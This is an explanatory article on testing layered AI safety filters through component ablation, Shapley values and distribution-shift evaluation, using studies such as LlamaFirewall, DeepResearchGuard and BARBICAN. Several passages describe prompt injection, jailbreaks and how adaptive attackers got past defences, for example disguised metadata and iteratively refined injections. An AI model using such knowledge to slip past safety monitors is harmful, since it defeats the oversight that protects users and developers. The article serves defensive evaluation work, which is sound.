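# Testing which parts of an AI safety filter do the work: component ablation and distribution-shift evaluation

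## What a safety filter is made of and how it is tested

An AI safety filter is the set of checks around an AI system that allow or block its inputs, outputs and actions. Developers add filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for monitoring what users send to Google's models. Most filters combine several checks, or layers: fixed rules, small trained classifiers, other language models and sometimes a person.

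A test usually gives all of a filter's layers together one score on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled cases. That score doesn't show which layer produced the result or whether the result would hold on different data. Researchers study the role of each layer through ablation, removing or replacing one layer and measuring what changes. They check whether the result holds on different data through distribution-shift evaluation, running the filter on data unlike the data used to build it.

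### The layers

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant, "Write a script that copies the saved browser passwords from every laptop in our office to one server. I run IT and we are migrating." Either an administrator or a thief could send this. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test domain partly because harmful prompts in that domain closely resemble ordinary defensive work.

Rules take the least computation of any layer. A rule matches a pattern in the text, such as the name of a known password-stealing tool. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a layer of 174 rules, all regular expressions (search patterns for text) that check the actions an AI agent proposes to take. The user above named no tool and used no telltale phrase, so we will assume that no rule matches.

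A guard model is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the guard models LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2 for comparison. Because a guard model learns from examples instead of a list, it can react to wording that no rule anticipates. For example, it might give the request a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of the assistant's own model, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a request. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the sums over all the word pieces of the input and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that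 checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable ability could double that cost.

That second language model, when a filter has one, is the judge, a general model prompted to give a safety verdict. Yang's judges choose between allow, warn, block and review. A judge can take the claim about the migration into account and might well return "review" here, which would send the request to a human reviewer. The reviewer can look for evidence that the user runs IT, but takes minutes, while the other layers take seconds or less.

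The layers also run at different times. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety measures. It distinguishes checks made before the model starts, during its computation and after it has answered. Rules, guard models and judges can run before or after because they need only text, whereas a probe needs access to the model's computation.

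### Three arrangements, and what happens to the leftovers

Whether the filter blocks the password request depends on how its layers connect. In the simplest arrangement, every layer processes every input and the filter combines their verdicts, for instance by blocking the input if any layer's verdict is "block". Another arrangement uses less compute by sending each layer only the inputs that earlier layers have not blocked. The judge then skips requests that a rule has already blocked but still processes all the others.

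In a routed cascade, a later layer receives only the inputs that an earlier layer passes on as doubtful. Kramár and colleagues built one with two thresholds on the probe's score. Inputs at or below the lower threshold go through, inputs at or above the upper threshold count as harmful, and a language model judges those in between. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the password request, at 0.6, would go to the language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant from Anthropic in which the first layer never blocks anything by itself. In one version, it flagged about 10% of traffic for a stronger classifier to examine and let the rest through.

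The way a filter's layers are arranged affects how their errors combine. If every layer checks every input and any layer can block it, a harmful request gets through only when all the layers miss it, but a harmless request is blocked when even one layer wrongly flags it. In a routed cascade, a harmful request that the first layer scores as clearly safe gets through even if the judge would have caught it.

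All three arrangements are in use. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) sorts 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system reads. Seven use routing, three send on whatever earlier layers have not blocked, six give every layer all the inputs of its type, and three are not described in enough detail to classify. Routing appears to be the norm among the large AI companies. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic, describes a common pattern in which a check that uses little compute runs on everything and a stronger check runs on whatever the first one flags.

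Any filter also needs a policy for inputs that its layers leave undecided. The judge may time out, or return "review" when no reviewer is on duty. A filter fails open if it lets such inputs through and fails closed if it blocks them. This choice can affect a lot of traffic. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran 25,000 prompts through BARBICAN, a fail-closed filter from their own group, with human review switched off. The earlier layers marked 7,453 prompts as doubtful. The fail-closed default blocked 2,830 of these, including 1,330 that the classifier had labeled benign.

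### Counting the errors

Take a test set of 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a filter with the following (invented) results.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Allowed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter fails to stop, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which is 10% in this test set.

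Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks every request has a recall of 100%. Most trained layers produce a score, and the filter acts when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the filter catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. A fair comparison of two filters therefore holds one of the rates fixed. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the thresholds of two filters so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the two withstood attack.

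AUC summarises a layer's scores without picking a threshold. It is the probability that the layer scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't show whether a threshold still works on new data. If new data raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but the old threshold would block many more harmless requests.

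The base rate of harmful requests matters when someone has to act on the filter's blocks. In the table, 90 of 135 blocked requests are harmful, or two in three. Suppose the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, handled traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in fifty would be correct. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş make the same point about security detectors in general, that their value depends on how common their target is.

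When a judge returns "review" on a harmful case, sending it to a human, it is not obvious whether to count that as a miss. Yang scored every result both ways. One judge returned "review" on 47 of the 560 cases it should have blocked, so its miss rate differs by 8.4 percentage points between the two scoring methods. Switching methods reversed five of the study's conclusions.

### Which layer produces the result?

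Suppose the filter in the table has four layers. All four may contribute to its 90 catches, or the judge may make nearly all of them while the other three add running costs and false positives. The obvious test is an ablation, which means switching off one layer, rerunning the same 1,000 requests and counting the catches. If catches fall from 90 to 70, that layer's measured contribution is 20, given the other three.

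Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers remove or damage part of a nervous system to find out what it does. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) cite its use on fruit flies and vertebrate brains, and apply it to two networks trained on images. The term reached AI much earlier, and Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, is usually credited with introducing it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Speech recognition systems had many separately engineered components, and it was unclear what each one contributed. By the late 1980s, AI methodologists were also recommending substitution, which replaces a sophisticated component with a deliberately simple one, because many systems fail completely when a component is missing.

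Machine learning researchers today use ablation mostly to check claims of improvement. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), a critique of the field's research habits, argues that papers often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single change accounts for the whole gain. It also argues that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Builders of safety filters still rely on it heavily. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's sample, the developers of 16 of the 19 defences measured what their layers contribute by removing or isolating them.

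### Does the result hold on other data?

An ablation result depends on the test data. A rule layer may add nothing on requests that the judge handles well but help considerably on requests where the judge is weak. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, Krishnamachari (2026) calls a test under only one set of conditions "an anecdote" rather than an evaluation.

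Machine learning developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This keeps a model from scoring well just by memorising individual cases, but the test data still comes from the same sources as the rest, with the same formatting and phrasing. A random split therefore contains almost no distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to build a filter and the data it processes in a test or in use.

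Tests for such shifts were developed in research on domain generalisation, the study of how to build models that predict well on kinds of data absent from their training. The standard test is called leave-one-domain-out, which *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) illustrates with pictures in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeat this with each style left out in turn, and average the four results. According to *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey of the field, the model cannot adapt to the new domain before the test, and some researchers report the result for the worst domain as well as the average. The worst result is probably more useful for a safety filter, because a good average can hide a kind of input on which the filter barely works.

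*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training performed as well as the best methods designed to help models generalize to new domains. Fomin later applied the same kind of test to classifiers of malicious prompts, holding out whole datasets of prompts instead of image styles.

### Four kinds of shift

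The simplest kind of distribution shift is a change in topic or wording. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked in one collection and 52.9% in another. The first figure makes the layer look better than it is, because rules were added whenever a case in that collection exposed a gap. The second collection covered topics that the default rules did not target, such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages.

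The format can change while the topic stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. This could happen to a probe that averages over its input, because one harmful sentence in a hundred pages of harmless text hardly changes the average.

Different families of attack use different techniques. Fomin's data include jailbreaks, which use devices like role-play to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and prompt injections, where the harmful instruction may be in an email or a retrieved document. A classifier that has learned to detect role-play may not detect instructions in emails. To check this, an evaluator leaves an entire category of attack out of the training data and then tests the classifier on it.

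Finally, the share of harmful traffic can change. Fomin's benchmark is 47% malicious, while the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of production traffic, including false alarms. The gap is nearly a thousandfold, although the figures are not strictly comparable because Anthropic's filter screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A drop in the harmful share can leave recall and the false positive rate unchanged, but it sharply lowers the proportion of blocks that are correct, as in the worked example above.

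### Shifted data and adaptive attackers

In all four cases, the inputs don't change in response to the filter. An adaptive attacker who is refused rewords the password request and keeps trying until a version passes. A 5% miss rate on a fixed dataset means that one harmful case in twenty gets through. An adaptive attacker searches for the cases in that 5%, and a phrasing that works once will probably work again.

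Yang states that the study's numbers cover only its own collections of actions and do not bound the worst case, because somebody who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Fomin likewise treats distribution shift and adversarial pressure separately, and cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences.

Papers differ on whether adaptive attacks count as a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues include adaptive red teaming, in which human or automated testers adjust their attacks to the defence, among their distribution shifts. Their results give a good reason to treat the two separately, because new probe designs improved accuracy on long inputs, but the techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

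The measurements also differ. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their final system for more than 1,700 hours, and reported the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts and the time it took to find the first one. Both numbers depend on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the filter. Testers can add a recorded attack to a dataset like any other prompt, so Kramár and colleagues score existing jailbreaks separately from the attacks that their automated red teaming produces.

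## Removing one layer at a time

A layer that adds 20 catches when three other layers are running might make 60 catches by itself. Developers publish both kinds of number as ablation results, so a reader needs to know which other layers were running to interpret either one.

### Four designs

Write v(S) for the result of running only the layers in the set S. The result might be the number of attacks stopped or the share of harmless tasks completed. The marginal contribution of layer i to a set S that doesn't include it is the change when a developer adds it:

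v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A layer's marginal contribution can vary with which other layers are on. In a stack of four, each layer has eight marginal contributions to measure, because each of the other three layers can be on or off. Developers use four designs, each measuring a different selection of these eight.

Testing each layer alone compares it with a run that has no layers, a baseline that matters because most models refuse some harmful requests without any filter. Removing one layer at a time compares the full stack with stacks that each lack a single layer. Adding layers in sequence starts with none and switches on one more at each step, so each layer's measured effect is only what it adds to those already running. Testing all subsets means running every possible combination of layers.

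| Design | What it measures for layer i | Runs for n layers | Runs for 4 layers | Runs for 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | Gain over no layers | n + 1 | 5 | 11 |
| One layer removed | Loss from the full stack | n + 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Layers added in sequence | Gain over the layers already added | n + 1 | 5 | 11 |
| All subsets | Every marginal contribution | 2ⁿ | 16 | 1,024 |

For a four-layer stack, the last design produces 32 marginal contributions, which is a lot to read. The Shapley value condenses them into one number per layer. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For layer i in a stack of n layers, it is

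φ(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i, and s is the number of layers in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of adding layers in which exactly the layers in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of a layer over all orders. The values of all the layers add up to the gain of the full stack over no layers, because the gains within any single order add up to that total.

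A developer can sometimes test every subset of layers with a single run. If every layer gives a verdict on every input, and no layer's verdict depends on another layer, the developer can store the verdicts and combine them afterwards. Each combination needs its own run when a layer rewrites text that another layer will read, or when blocking something changes what an AI agent does next.

### Three layers, two of them redundant

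Suppose a developer tests a stack on 100 attacks. Layers A and B each catch the same 60, and layer C catches 20 others. The full stack catches 80. There are six orders in which to add the layers, with these gains:

| Order of addition | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
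| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Tested alone, layers A, B and C catch 60, 60 and 20 attacks, which adds up to 140 catches on 100 attacks. Removing only A or only B loses no catches, and removing only C loses 20, so these losses account for only 20 of the 80 attacks the full filter catches. C catches the fewest attacks when tested alone, but it is the only layer whose removal reduces the number caught.

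These numbers suit different decisions. A developer who can run only one layer needs the results for each layer alone. One who already runs all three and wants to save compute needs the number of catches lost when each layer is removed, which shows that either A or B can be dropped without losing a catch. Adding layers in sequence suits a developer who is building a stack and wants to know whether the next layer is worth adding to those already in place. Shapley values divide credit for the whole result among the layers. They don't predict the effect of any particular change, and in this example no removal from the full stack loses 30 catches.

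A layer can be useful even if removing it alone doesn't reduce the number of attacks caught. Removing A loses no catches because B stops the same attacks, and the reverse is also true. A developer who removed both layers because of these results would lose 60 of the 80 catches. The overlap also provides a backup, since B still stops the same 60 attacks if A crashes or an attacker learns how to get past A alone. A benchmark run in which every layer works normally doesn't measure this benefit. However, a second layer uses compute and may block harmless requests that the first would have allowed.

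Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe a case where layers overlap only partly. Their system lets a language model operate a company's business software and checks permissions, data fields and ambiguous names before an action runs. They tested 25 scenarios on the full system and on a version with some safety layers disabled. Without those layers, the business software's own authorization checks still caught most of the violations. But in two cases the model changed the wrong record, and the software accepted the change because the user had permission and the data was in the right format. Only the layers that ask the user to clarify or confirm an action could have stopped these errors.

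The version with layers disabled also completed fewer tasks, 17 compared with 23. Sohail and Haider attribute this to the specific error messages the checks return, which helped the model correct itself. They disabled several layers at once, so their comparison can't show what any single layer contributed, and they tested only 25 scenarios. It does show that when layers overlap on most violations, the overlap can still leave out an important kind.

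Layers overlap when they stop the same attacks, and a developer can only find that out by running the layers in different combinations. Developers sometimes argue from the design of a stack instead. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes three layers for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. One screens the user's message, another restricts which instructions the model may follow according to where they came from, and the last checks the output. The paper's argument is that no layer is redundant because each deals with a different stage of an attack. This doesn't follow, because A and B could sit at opposite ends of a pipeline and still catch the same 60 attacks.

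### How the order of addition assigns credit

Deep research agents are systems that plan an investigation, search the web and write a report. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built DeepResearchGuard, a filter for these agents. It has four judges, called guards, which check the user's query, the research plan, the sources found and the finished report. The query, plan and report guards each assign a severity from 1 to 3. At 3 the filter normally stops the process, and at 1 or 2 it rewrites the problematic content and continues. The research guard scores the sources and marks malicious ones.

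The developers tested the filter on a benchmark of 828 queries, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model doing the research. They added the guards one at a time, in the order the guards run.

| Guards running | Defence success rate | Gain in points | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.41% | | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | 12.65 | 6.39% |
| Input, plan | 48.43% | 3.37 | 6.51% |
| Input, plan, research | 50.12% | 1.69 | 6.75% |
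| All four | 53.73% | 3.61 | 6.51% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the input guard makes the largest marginal contribution, 12.65 of the 21.32 points gained. That is correct for this order, one of 24 possible. A plainly harmful query might be caught by the input guard, by the plan guard when the agent proposes how to research it, or by the output guard when the report is finished. Whichever guard the developer adds first gets the credit for catching it.

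The size of this effect depends on a run missing from the ablation, with the three later guards but no input guard. To use invented numbers, if that run reached 50%, the input guard's contribution to the full stack would be 3.73 points instead of 12.65, about the same as the output guard's 3.61. If it reached only 40%, the input guard would contribute 13.73 points, and the published conclusion would look much stronger.

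With o4-mini, the input guard missed 36% of harmful queries, while the plan guard missed 10% of harmful plans. These rates come from different material, but they suggest that the plan guard might have gained far more than 3.37 points if it had gone first.

Adding guards in sequence does give two of the results that other designs would produce. The first gain is the effect of the input guard alone, and the last gain equals the loss from removing the output guard from the full stack. The developers ran five of the 16 possible combinations. Three more runs would have given the loss from removing each guard, and running all 11 remaining combinations would have given exact Shapley values.

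Changing the guard model can improve the filter as much as adding guards. When Huang and colleagues replaced o4-mini with GPT-5 as the guard model, the full filter's defence success rate rose from 53.73% to 62.53%. This gain of 8.80 points is slightly larger than the 8.67 points from adding the last three guards together. The filter's effect also depends on the model doing the research. The full filter added 21.32 points when that model was o4-mini, but only 10.02 when it was GPT-5, which started from a higher baseline. The guards' individual contributions must therefore also differ between the two models.

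The research guard's gain of 1.69 points amounts to at most 14 of the 828 queries. The agents search the live web, and the developers note that results can vary with what is available there, so a gain this small could change if someone repeated the test.

### Two layers, alone and together

Testing every combination of two layers takes four runs: neither layer, each alone, and both together. Two published studies did this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out everyday tasks while some of the tool results they read contain planted instructions. Both studies report attack success and the share of tasks the agents complete when not under attack.

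*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) tested two layers of an open-source filter that Meta uses in production. PromptGuard 2 is a guard model with 86 million parameters that looks for typical jailbreak phrasing in messages from the user and from tools. AlignmentCheck uses a judge model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in this test, to check the agent's reasoning and actions for departures from the user's goal. With neither layer, attacks succeeded in 17.63% of cases and the agents completed 47.73% of their tasks. These rates fell to 7.53% and 47.01% with PromptGuard 2 alone, 2.89% and 43.09% with AlignmentCheck alone, and 1.75% and 42.68% with both.

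Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two layers that edit text instead of blocking it. The Minimizer removes private information the task doesn't need before the agent sends text to a tool. The Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from what the tool sends back. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 57.69% of cases with neither layer, 18.15% with the Minimizer alone, and 0% with the Sanitizer, with or without the Minimizer. Without an attack, the agent completed 83.02% of its tasks with neither layer, 70.01% with the Minimizer, 74.09% with the Sanitizer, and 58.41% with both.

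Subtracting these rates gives each layer's marginal contributions, in percentage points. The costs are the drops in tasks completed without an attack.

| Layer | Attack success removed, alone | Attack success removed, other layer on | Shapley value | Task cost, alone | Task cost, other layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 10.10 | 1.14 | 5.62 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| AlignmentCheck | 14.74 | 5.78 | 10.26 | 4.64 | 4.33 |
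| Minimizer | 39.54 | 0.00 | 19.77 | 13.01 | 15.68 |
| Sanitizer | 57.69 | 18.15 | 37.92 | 8.93 | 11.60 |

PromptGuard 2 reduces successful attacks nearly nine times as much on its own as it does when added to AlignmentCheck. PromptGuard 2 alone lowered the attack success rate by 10.10 points, AlignmentCheck alone lowered it by 14.74, and the two together lowered it by 15.88. The test counted an attack as stopped if either layer flagged it, so both layers caught attacks accounting for 8.96 points. AlignmentCheck would therefore have stopped almost nine in ten of the attacks that PromptGuard 2 stopped, even though the two layers read different messages. Keeping PromptGuard 2 may still be sensible, because it is small and fast and lowers task completion by less than half a point when AlignmentCheck is on.

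Chennabasappa and colleagues applied the layers to stored records of ten models doing the tasks, without rerunning any agents. They counted an attack as stopped if a layer raised a flag at any point in the record, so a flag raised after the harmful action would also count. Stored records also can't show whether an agent would have finished its task after the filter removed a malicious web page, since the test treats any flagged run as over. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that the recorded attacks all belong to one narrow class, and that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against others. Its contribution of 10.10 points may not carry over to attacks that avoid the usual jailbreak phrasing.

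The Minimizer looks worse. Adding it to the Sanitizer stops no further attacks and lowers the task completion rate by almost 16 points, because it sometimes deletes information that the task needs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore recommend the Sanitizer alone, which is clearly the better choice on this benchmark. But the Sanitizer had already stopped every attack, so this result doesn't show whether the Minimizer could stop attacks that the Sanitizer misses.

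Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmark's attacks are weak, and they built stronger ones. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, they first tried the standard attacks, then planted text disguised as harmless metadata, and finally had a language model refine the attacks over ten rounds using information about the defence. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% to 30%. They report no result for both layers together on these attacks. The Minimizer mainly helps when an attacker is trying to extract private data, so it might well stop some of the attacks that got past the Sanitizer, and then it would no longer look redundant.

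The baseline attack success rate can also distort a layer's measured contribution. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 68.75% to 16.33%, a contribution of 52 points. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this benchmark forces the attacker's tools on the agent even when it hasn't selected them. When they let the agent choose its own tools, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded only 9.25% of the time, so no layer could contribute more than 9.25 points.

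The measured drops in task completion are also uncertain. The Sanitizer's drop of 8.93 points is the difference between two averages that each vary by more than 5 points between runs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In seven of them the agent had made its own mistake, and in only two had the Sanitizer deleted something necessary. On a third benchmark, τ-bench, the agent completed more tasks with the Sanitizer (59.09%) than without it (51.73%). The drop from using the Minimizer alongside the Sanitizer is probably real, because it is larger than the variation between runs.

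A similar pattern appears in systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests three layers that defend such a system against planted false passages. The layer that filters retrieved passages improved the result by 0.435 alone and by 0.148 when the layer that checks the generated answer was also on. The filter removed the same passages that the answer check would have rejected, and the answer check still withheld some answers that would have been correct. The paper argues that evaluators should test layered defences as whole configurations, because changing one layer at a time gives only one of the two numbers.

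### When adding a part makes things worse

Testing every subset becomes more informative as the number of parts grows. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five components of an AI agent. The components are planning instructions, tool access, a working memory, a structured reasoning format and a prompt to reflect on each step. They are meant to make a language model more capable and are not safety layers, but the method is the same, and the study gives exact Shapley values from real measurements.

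In the main experiment, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer. The Shapley values were 0.177 for tools, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Adding planning lowered the score on average over all the orders in which the components can be added.

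Liu calls it interference whenever adding a component to a set lowers the score. Over ten repetitions, the agent scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. The result depends heavily on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent solved 22% with tools alone, 24% with all five components, and 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection. Model size also matters. Adding reflection to tools lowered the HotpotQA score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.072 and raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model by the same amount, but this comparison uses only a single run of each.

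Adding a safety layer cannot reduce the number of attacks stopped if any layer can block and no layer changes what the others see. It can still cause false positives and unfinished tasks, so an ablation that counts only attacks is incomplete. A layer that rewrites text could reduce the number of attacks stopped, because its edits could remove a clue that another layer needs.

### What a full test costs

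Each additional layer doubles the number of subsets. Testing Liu's 32 subsets on 100 questions took 3,200 evaluations for a single pass over one benchmark. With many layers, an evaluator can estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of layer orders instead of all of them.

Even this is arguably unnecessary. Liu fitted a formula that gives each component one effect, regardless of what else is running, and it explained 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding terms for pairs of components made predictions for held-out subsets worse. If the layers of a safety filter behaved like this, a few runs would be enough to estimate all their effects.

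I wouldn't expect this to hold for most safety filters. One component, tools, dominates Liu's results, so a fixed effect for it alone explains a lot. A developer needs to know how a filter's layers overlap. The same kind of formula, fitted to all eight subsets of A, B and C, would give A a fixed effect of 30 catches, even though removing A from the full stack loses none. Liu's data also contain many exceptions. In 183 of 325 comparisons, a component helped a larger set more than a smaller one, or hurt it less. In most of the largest such differences, a component that hurt the smaller set helped the larger one. Liu doesn't claim that 183 of 325 differs from what chance would give, but concludes that adding the best-looking component at each step is an unreliable way to build an agent.

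A search can replace the full test when the aim is only to find a good configuration. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, first ran 150 prompts through every combination of four safety instructions, each on or off, and three content filter settings, for 48 configurations in all. An automated search made 24 trials on 30 prompts each and then retested the best five on all 150. It found configurations about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. But the search shows little about what each layer contributes, because it concentrates its trials on combinations that look promising.

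The grid also shows how noisy small tests are. The filter's "mild" setting replaces any output that a classifier scores at 0.5 or above, and the "strict" setting replaces only those at 0.8 or above. Despite the names, the mild setting replaces everything the strict one would. Yet without any safety instructions, attacks asking for malware succeeded 44% of the time with the mild setting and 38% with the strict one. That is a difference of three prompts out of 50, probably due to random variation in the model's answers. A marginal contribution of the same size in this grid would be just as hard to interpret. Abdulkadir also acknowledges that the filter's classifier is the one that scores the results, so the scores miss any harmful output that the classifier fails to recognize.

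It helps to compare two configurations on the same inputs, because only the inputs where their outcomes differ are evidence about which is better. Suppose removing a layer changes five outcomes, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. This result is therefore weak evidence that the layer matters, whether the test set has 50 inputs or 5,000.

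### What developers report

Few developers of layered defences test every subset of layers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş list the ablation design, if any, used for each of the 19 prompt-injection defences in their sample. The breakdown below groups the defences by main design.

| Main design | Defences |
|---|---|
| Layers or modes alone, sometimes also combined | 8 |
| Layers added in sequence | 4 |
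| Components removed | 3 |
| All subsets | 1 |
| No measurement of individual layers | 3 |

The groups overlap somewhat. One of the four defences with a sequence of additions also has results for each part alone. LlamaFirewall and the two firewalls are in the first group, although testing two layers alone and combined covers all subsets. The only defence listed under all subsets is the three-layer framework for chatbots, so its developers could at least check their claim that no layer is redundant.

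Papers use different designs, so the contributions they report for each layer are hard to compare. A layer like A in the worked example would get credit for 60 catches in the first group and none in the third. In the second group, it would get credit for 60 if the developer added it before B and none if the developer added it after.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe their 19 defences as a sample, not a systematic review. They found 12 through keyword searches and seven through a documented search with fixed criteria, and one of the 19 is their own earlier system. They relied on what each paper reports about its evaluation. A language model helped classify the papers, and the two researchers checked its work. The counts are a reasonable guide to common practice, but they don't support precise claims about the whole field.

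Two omissions are so common in the sample that its limits hardly affect the finding. None of the 19 papers reports the class balance (the proportions of harmful and harmless inputs) of the traffic that reaches a later layer. Only one fully states what happens to a layer's inputs when the developer deletes that layer, and three more state it in part. The second omission matters little in a stack where every layer sees every input, because the remaining layers still decide each case. But in a routed cascade, deleting the judge leaves the doubtful inputs without a verdict, so the judge's measured contribution depends on whether the stack allows those inputs (fails open) or blocks them (fails closed).

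## When a layer sees only doubtful inputs

When a developer deletes a layer from a routed cascade, most of the measured effect can come from the rule for undecided inputs. In *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant* (2026), Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş separate this rule's effect from the effect of the layer's own verdicts in BARBICAN, their group's fail-closed filter. They had its source code and records, so they could alter one layer and rerun the whole system.

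### How BARBICAN reaches a decision

BARBICAN sits between a language model and the outside tools it calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. It has four layers. A rule layer matches known attack patterns. A semantic layer compares the meaning of an input with 215 stored texts and produces a risk score. A calibration layer sets two thresholds, one for review and a higher one for blocking. Inputs that score between the thresholds go to the arbitration layer, a small classifier that labels each one malicious or benign.

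The gateway always blocks an input labeled "malicious". An input labeled "benign" normally stays in review, and because the tests ran with human review switched off, the gateway blocks almost everything still there. The input is released only if it meets the eight conditions of a release gate, or if the remaining evidence of an attack is weak enough for a separate rule to release it.

The project's own text generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 test prompts, and the other 4,481 come from four public collections. Half of the 25,000 are attacks. In the normal run, BARBICAN blocked 10,084 of the 12,500 attacks (80.67% recall) and 520 of the 12,500 harmless prompts (a 4.16% false positive rate). The arbitration layer received 7,453 prompts. Each experiment reran the live system on all 25,000 prompts, and a rerun with no changes matched the original decision on every prompt.

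### Four ways to alter a layer

Suppose a retrieved document contains an instruction to email a customer list to an outside address, and its risk score falls between the two thresholds.

Deletion switches the arbitration layer off. BARBICAN's own off switch marks the document as allowed, although a later step can still block it.

Substitution keeps the layer running but replaces its verdict with "malicious" for every input in one run and "benign" for every input in another. The document still goes to arbitration, and all the later rules still apply. Comparing the two runs shows how many decisions depend on the verdict.

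Repair corrects a fault in the layer and changes nothing else. It was possible here because the researchers discovered that the classifier had been reading garbled text.

A transplant replaces the layer with a different classifier and keeps the routing, thresholds and later rules the same. The main experiment used PromptGuard 2, the guard model from Meta's filter. A developer can try a transplant whenever a stronger component exists, whereas a repair requires a broken one.

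| Change to the arbitration layer | Decisions changed | For the worse | For the better | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 80.67% |
| Deletion (BARBICAN's own switch) | 674 | 673 | 1 | 75.29% |
| Constant "malicious" | 12 | 0 | 12 | 80.77% |
| Constant "benign" | 140 | 140 | 0 | 79.55% |
| Repair | 55 | 48 | 7 | 80.34% |
| Transplant of PromptGuard 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 80.74% |

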